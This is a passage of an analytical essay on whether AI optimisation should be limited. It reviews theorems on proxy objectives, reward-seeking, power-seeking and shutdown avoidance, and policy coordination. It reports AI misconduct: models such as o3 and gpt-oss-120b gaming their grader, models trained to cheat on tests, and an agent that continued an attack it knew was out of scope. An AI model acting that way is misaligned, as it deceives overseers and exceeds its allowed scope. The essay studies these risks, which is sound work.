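Marklund and colleagues also assume that the objective is fixed before the agent learns about its environment, which is why the designer in the simple case has to prepare for a million groups. If the agent could find out which group is attainable and then ask, the designer would need to identify a safe outcome in only that group, which takes about 10 bits. They suggest this kind of continual learning as a way around their result, with the agent learning from feedback on its behaviour, from questions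 about outcomes it is unsure of, and from the environment itself. They leave it to future research to establish when this would prevent a catastrophe.

Continual learning also has drawbacks. If the designer can only answer yes or no to each proposed outcome, and one in a thousand is safe, finding a safe one takes about a thousand questions on average. The designer must also be able to recognise a safe outcome from a description, before the agent acts. And as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell showed, a robot can do great damage between check-ins. An agent that learns preferences as it goes must therefore hold back while it is unsure, so its actions still need a limit even if its capability does not.

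The theorem doesn't cover objectives based on the actions themselves. A designer could forbid the coding agent from editing the simulator, or use a design like MONA, in which an overseer approves each step. These approaches fall outside the theorem only if they depend on the action itself. A rule that penalises edits recorded in a log is still an objective about outcomes if the agent can change the log.

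### Why some optimisation beats none

Marklund and colleagues also prove that moderate optimisation pressure can be useful, a result they call Goldilocks' Law. The agent starts by choosing at random among the policies that look best to someone who knows nothing about the environment. It then maximises a proxy, with a penalty on its KL divergence from that starting point. However little information about people's preferences the designer can provide, some proxy and some level of pressure give a better average result than the best uninformed policy.

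The proof uses a proxy that adds independent noise to a small multiple, η, of the true reward. As the pressure β rises from zero, policies with above-average proxy scores become more likely. The noise favours good and bad policies equally, so its effect cancels out on average. The average true reward therefore starts to rise at a rate of η times the variance in true reward among the policies.

For example, suppose an agent can choose between two plans that look equally good beforehand but are worth 0.7 and 0.3. Without optimisation, the average value is 0.5. The variance is 0.04, so with η = 0.1 the average rises by 0.004 per unit of β. At β = 0.1 it is about 0.5004.

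The guaranteed improvement can be this small. The theorem also doesn't show that a developer's existing proxy will produce any improvement, since a proxy that favours the worse plan does harm from the start. Together the two theorems support the rise and fall that Gao and colleagues measured, but a developer would still have to find the best level of pressure by experiment.

### From training errors to a principled limit

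Maier and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from the ordinary limitations of machine learning. They begin by rejecting the assumption that training produces a model that satisfies its objective. Write L for the average loss on real cases, meaning how badly a model does by its stated objective. Let f be the model that training produces, e the model of the same kind that best fits the training data, c the model of that kind that does best on real cases, and b the best possible model of any kind. The gap between f and b is

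L(f) − L(b) = [L(f) − L(e)] + [L(e) − L(c)] + [L(c) − L(b)].

The terms on the right are the optimisation error, which arises because training doesn't find the exact minimum; the estimation error, which comes from limited data; and the approximation error, which comes from the model's limited size and design. Maier and colleagues assume that none of the three is negative. The optimisation error can be negative, however, because stopping training early sometimes gives a model that does better on new cases than the one that best fits the training data. The total is still almost never zero, so their conclusion holds.

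Estimation error matters most to their argument because it changes the objective the model learns. An image model whose training pictures show insects mainly among leaves may learn to recognise leaves instead. The other two errors mostly make the model worse at its objective, which isn't obviously dangerous. Misspecification would remain even if training were perfect.

The argument then becomes more speculative. Maier and colleagues think that strong optimisation will plausibly make results worse by default, because the gap between proxy and goal can grow in any direction that the objective leaves open. They also draw on instrumental convergence, the idea that some sub-goals help with almost any final goal. An agent usually achieves more if it keeps running, gains resources and avoids correction, so strong optimisation would favour agents that do these things. Developers can't reliably train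 this behaviour out, because nobody can define it exactly and a trained model might not follow the definition anyway. Beyond some level of capability, people would permanently lose control.

Maier and colleagues conclude that developers need a "principled limit" on optimisation because nobody can know in advance where the proxy will fail or where people will lose control. They suggest either stopping training early, with a safety margin, or using a model with too little capacity for optimisation to go further.

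Their argument leaves open where to put the limit. A safety margin is measured from a known danger, and their argument depends on not knowing where the danger begins. Engineers can find out how much load a beam will bear by breaking a few, but nobody can run a similar test for an irreversible loss of control.

A developer can still decide whether to increase optimisation further. Suppose that optimising harder brings an extra gain of 1 on each task, but sometimes causes a loss instead. If the loss is 10, the increase is worthwhile if the chance of a loss is below about 9%. If the loss is 1,000, the chance must be below about 0.1%. About 3,000 trials without a failure would establish this with 95% confidence, if the system behaves in the trials as it would in use. If the loss is a million, the developer would need about 3 million such trials, in an environment that could contain the damage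 from a failure.

Testing can therefore set a limit for moderate harms, such as deleted files. It can't provide enough evidence to set one for the most extreme harms, so any limit there will rest on arguments like those of Maier and colleagues. Their two methods also have a gap, because they restrict only training. A company could still train a small model, stop training early, and then have the model generate a million candidates or work on a task for a week.

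### Do trained models pursue reward?

Both arguments are about systems that push an objective towards its maximum. One reply is that reinforcement learning doesn't generally produce agents that aim at reward. Reward strengthens whatever reasoning led to it. A robot rewarded for putting rubbish in a bin was probably attending to the rubbish, so training makes it better at noticing rubbish and putting it away. If the robot later learns that pressing a button also delivers reward, it has no particular reason to press the button, because training has never strengthened any reasoning about reward. Training reinforces whatever goes along with reward, so if the bin was always red, it also reinforces approaching red objects.

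Højmark and colleagues accept that a model can reliably earn high reward without any concept of reward. But language models have read about rewards and graders before reinforcement learning begins, so they can reason about the grader early enough for training to strengthen the habit. This explanation fits the late version of o3, which kept or broke its promise depending on what it believed about the grader. In the same study, the open model gpt-oss-120b shifted its behaviour towards the grader's supposed preference by an average of 33 percentage points, and versions trained to cheat on tests shifted by 86 points. Olmo 3 remains a counterexample, because vigji found no such effect in it.

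The reply weakens the information theorem less than it might seem to. A model that has learned some other goal still learned it from data with limited information about what people want. If the model maximises that goal, the same reasoning applies. The theorem doesn't apply if the model isn't a maximiser, for example because it has many separate habits that each apply in particular situations. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that models with frozen weights don't explicitly optimise an objective in use, and leave open when such models would behave as if they did.

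Maier and colleagues agree with the reply that a trained model won't pursue exactly the objective its developers wrote. They see this as a further danger, since developers then don't know what the model is pursuing. The reply also doesn't help when software around the model does the maximising, as in best-of-n.

### Would a capable system seek power?

Maier and colleagues' argument also depends on the claim that capable agents will resist control. They cite a 2021 theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues, which shows that in certain environments most reward functions favour keeping options open. Suppose a far-sighted agent can either shut down permanently or enter a room with three states and stay in whichever it prefers. If the four possible final states have different rewards, the best one is in the room for three-quarters of the ways to assign those rewards, so in this sense most agents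 would avoid being shut down.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that this doesn't show that an agent would want power enough to accept the permanent disempowerment of humanity, which a catastrophe would require. Power in the theorem means being in a good position to achieve one's goals, and an agent could want that in order to help people. Valuing something also doesn't mean being willing to do anything to get it. Money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law.

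Thorstad also questions what the counting can show. He imagines replacing the shutdown state with Dreamland, a network of harmless states where the agent can count sheep, for example, but can never leave. If Dreamland has 30 states and the room still has three, about 91% of the ways to assign rewards favour Dreamland. Either developers have an easy way to make agents harmless, or counting reward functions reveals little about how a real agent would behave. Thorstad has considerable sympathy for the second answer. Training doesn't assign values at random, just as a person who helps an old lady across the street wasn't equally likely to become someone who would rob her. Maier and colleagues cite Thorstad's earlier paper, *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), as a criticism of instrumental convergence, but they don't answer it.

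These objections weaken the general case that almost any capable agent would seek power, but they don't show that developers will train agents to have the right values. Thorstad's evidence on that point is thinner. He asked GPT-4o, an old model, to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. When he asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up the research, it refused and gave good moral reasons. He takes this as an example of how well language models understand what people mean, which makes them less likely to exploit a badly worded goal.

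However, a system can understand a limit and still ignore it. One agent in the Hugging Face incident wrote in its reasoning that the attack was outside the intended scope, but continued because "task impossible, peers doing it". Thorstad has a stronger argument when he says that no known failure comes close to the scale of a catastrophe. Marklund and colleagues also describe most known examples of reward hacking as benign.

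Marklund and colleagues' theorem doesn't depend on power-seeking, so Thorstad's criticism doesn't apply to it directly. But the theorem has a similar problem to the one he criticises, because both theorems are based on a wide range of possible preferences and neither models how people and training narrow that range.

### Narrow metrics or advanced capability?

In *Narrow Metrics Teach AI Agents to Cheat, Hack, and Flatter*, the economist Daron Acemoglu (2026) agrees that current agents are dangerous but argues that the cause is companies training models hard on imperfect measures such as user approval, engagement and the share of tasks completed. He sees no compelling evidence that models would escape human control if companies trained and monitored them better. Anthropic's analysis of its security incidents supports part of this diagnosis, since the company attributed them to recklessness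 in the narrow pursuit of a task.

Acemoglu suspects that the way companies add skills makes the problem worse. They adjust the weights of the whole model for each new kind of task, such as coding or legal work, and achieving a high score on one task may cause distortions elsewhere. He admits nobody can know this for sure. He proposes simpler measures that are harder to game, and models confined to clearly defined domains. He compares today's models to cars with impressive engines but faulty steering and brakes, and says people shouldn't rely on them until they are roadworthy.

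Gray Swan's results fit the view that capability isn't the main cause, since some of the most capable models cheated least. But confining a model to one domain is itself a limit, which in Marklund and colleagues' terms reduces the number of situations the objective has to cover. In the table above, raising attainability from one in a million to one in a thousand cuts the minimum from a megabyte to a kilobyte, which shows how much this could help. A simple measure is a good idea only within such a domain, because for a general agent it would omit more of what people value. The content feed in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example went wrong through this kind of omission.

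Acemoglu's position also depends on what happens to errors as capability grows. A metric that is good enough for a weak agent may fail for a stronger one. In Pan and colleagues' traffic simulation, the metric was flawed, but the flaw did no damage until the agent became more capable. Developers who follow Acemoglu's advice would therefore have to retest their metrics with each stronger model.

### What a limit costs

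Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that constraining an agent's capabilities also limits the value it can produce, and say that reducing the risk without this loss is an important open problem. The size of the loss depends on the errors in the proxy. In the earlier example with normally distributed errors, a limit at the top 1% of outcomes would lose almost half the benefit of selecting the top one in a million, with no gain in safety. If optimising the proxy has already passed the point where results peak, the same limit would improve them. A general limit would also apply to searches for formal proofs, where more optimisation does little harm.

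Limiting a very capable system could delay enormous benefits, such as a cure for cancer. Thorstad quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who writes that someone dies of cancer every 3.5 seconds. That is about 9 million people a year. A limit that delayed a cure by one year would save lives on balance only if it cut the chance of a catastrophe that killed everyone alive by more than about 0.11 percentage points. This calculation leaves out future generations and every other benefit of AI, and it assumes that the system would have found the cure without the limit. Both sides therefore need an estimate of the risk. A reduction of one percentage point would justify several years of delay, but a reduction of one in a million would justify hardly any.

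A developer also has to consider its rivals. If the harm falls mainly on its own users, as with a flattering chatbot or an agent that deletes files, a limit protects those users whatever other companies do. Some customers may prefer the restrained product.

A loss of control would affect everyone, so one company's restraint achieves much less. Suppose there are five developers, and each one that runs its systems without a limit gains 1 unit but adds 2 percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe in which every developer would lose 30 units. Going without a limit looks worthwhile to each developer, because it gains 1 unit and adds only 0.6 to its own expected losses. But if all five do it, each gains 1 and loses an expected 3, which leaves it 2 units worse off than if all had accepted the limit. If only one accepts the limit, it loses an expected 2.4 units, more than the 2 it would lose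 by joining the others. The total risk falls only from 10% to 8%, and perhaps by less if that developer's customers move to the other four.

These numbers are invented, but they show why a developer that believes in the danger might continue anyway and still want a rule for everyone. Acemoglu notes that Elon Musk and the heads of Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI have joined calls to "pace" the development of frontier AI, which means advancing more slowly, with more attention to monitoring and safeguards. Pacing would give developers time to improve their objectives and tests, but it doesn't restrict how strongly a finished system optimises.

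A shared limit on optimisation would be harder to enforce than a slower pace. Each company would need to know that the others were keeping to it. Inspectors could check how much computing power went into a training run, but a company can change how many candidates a system draws, or how many times an agent may try again, in a minute and without anyone outside noticing.
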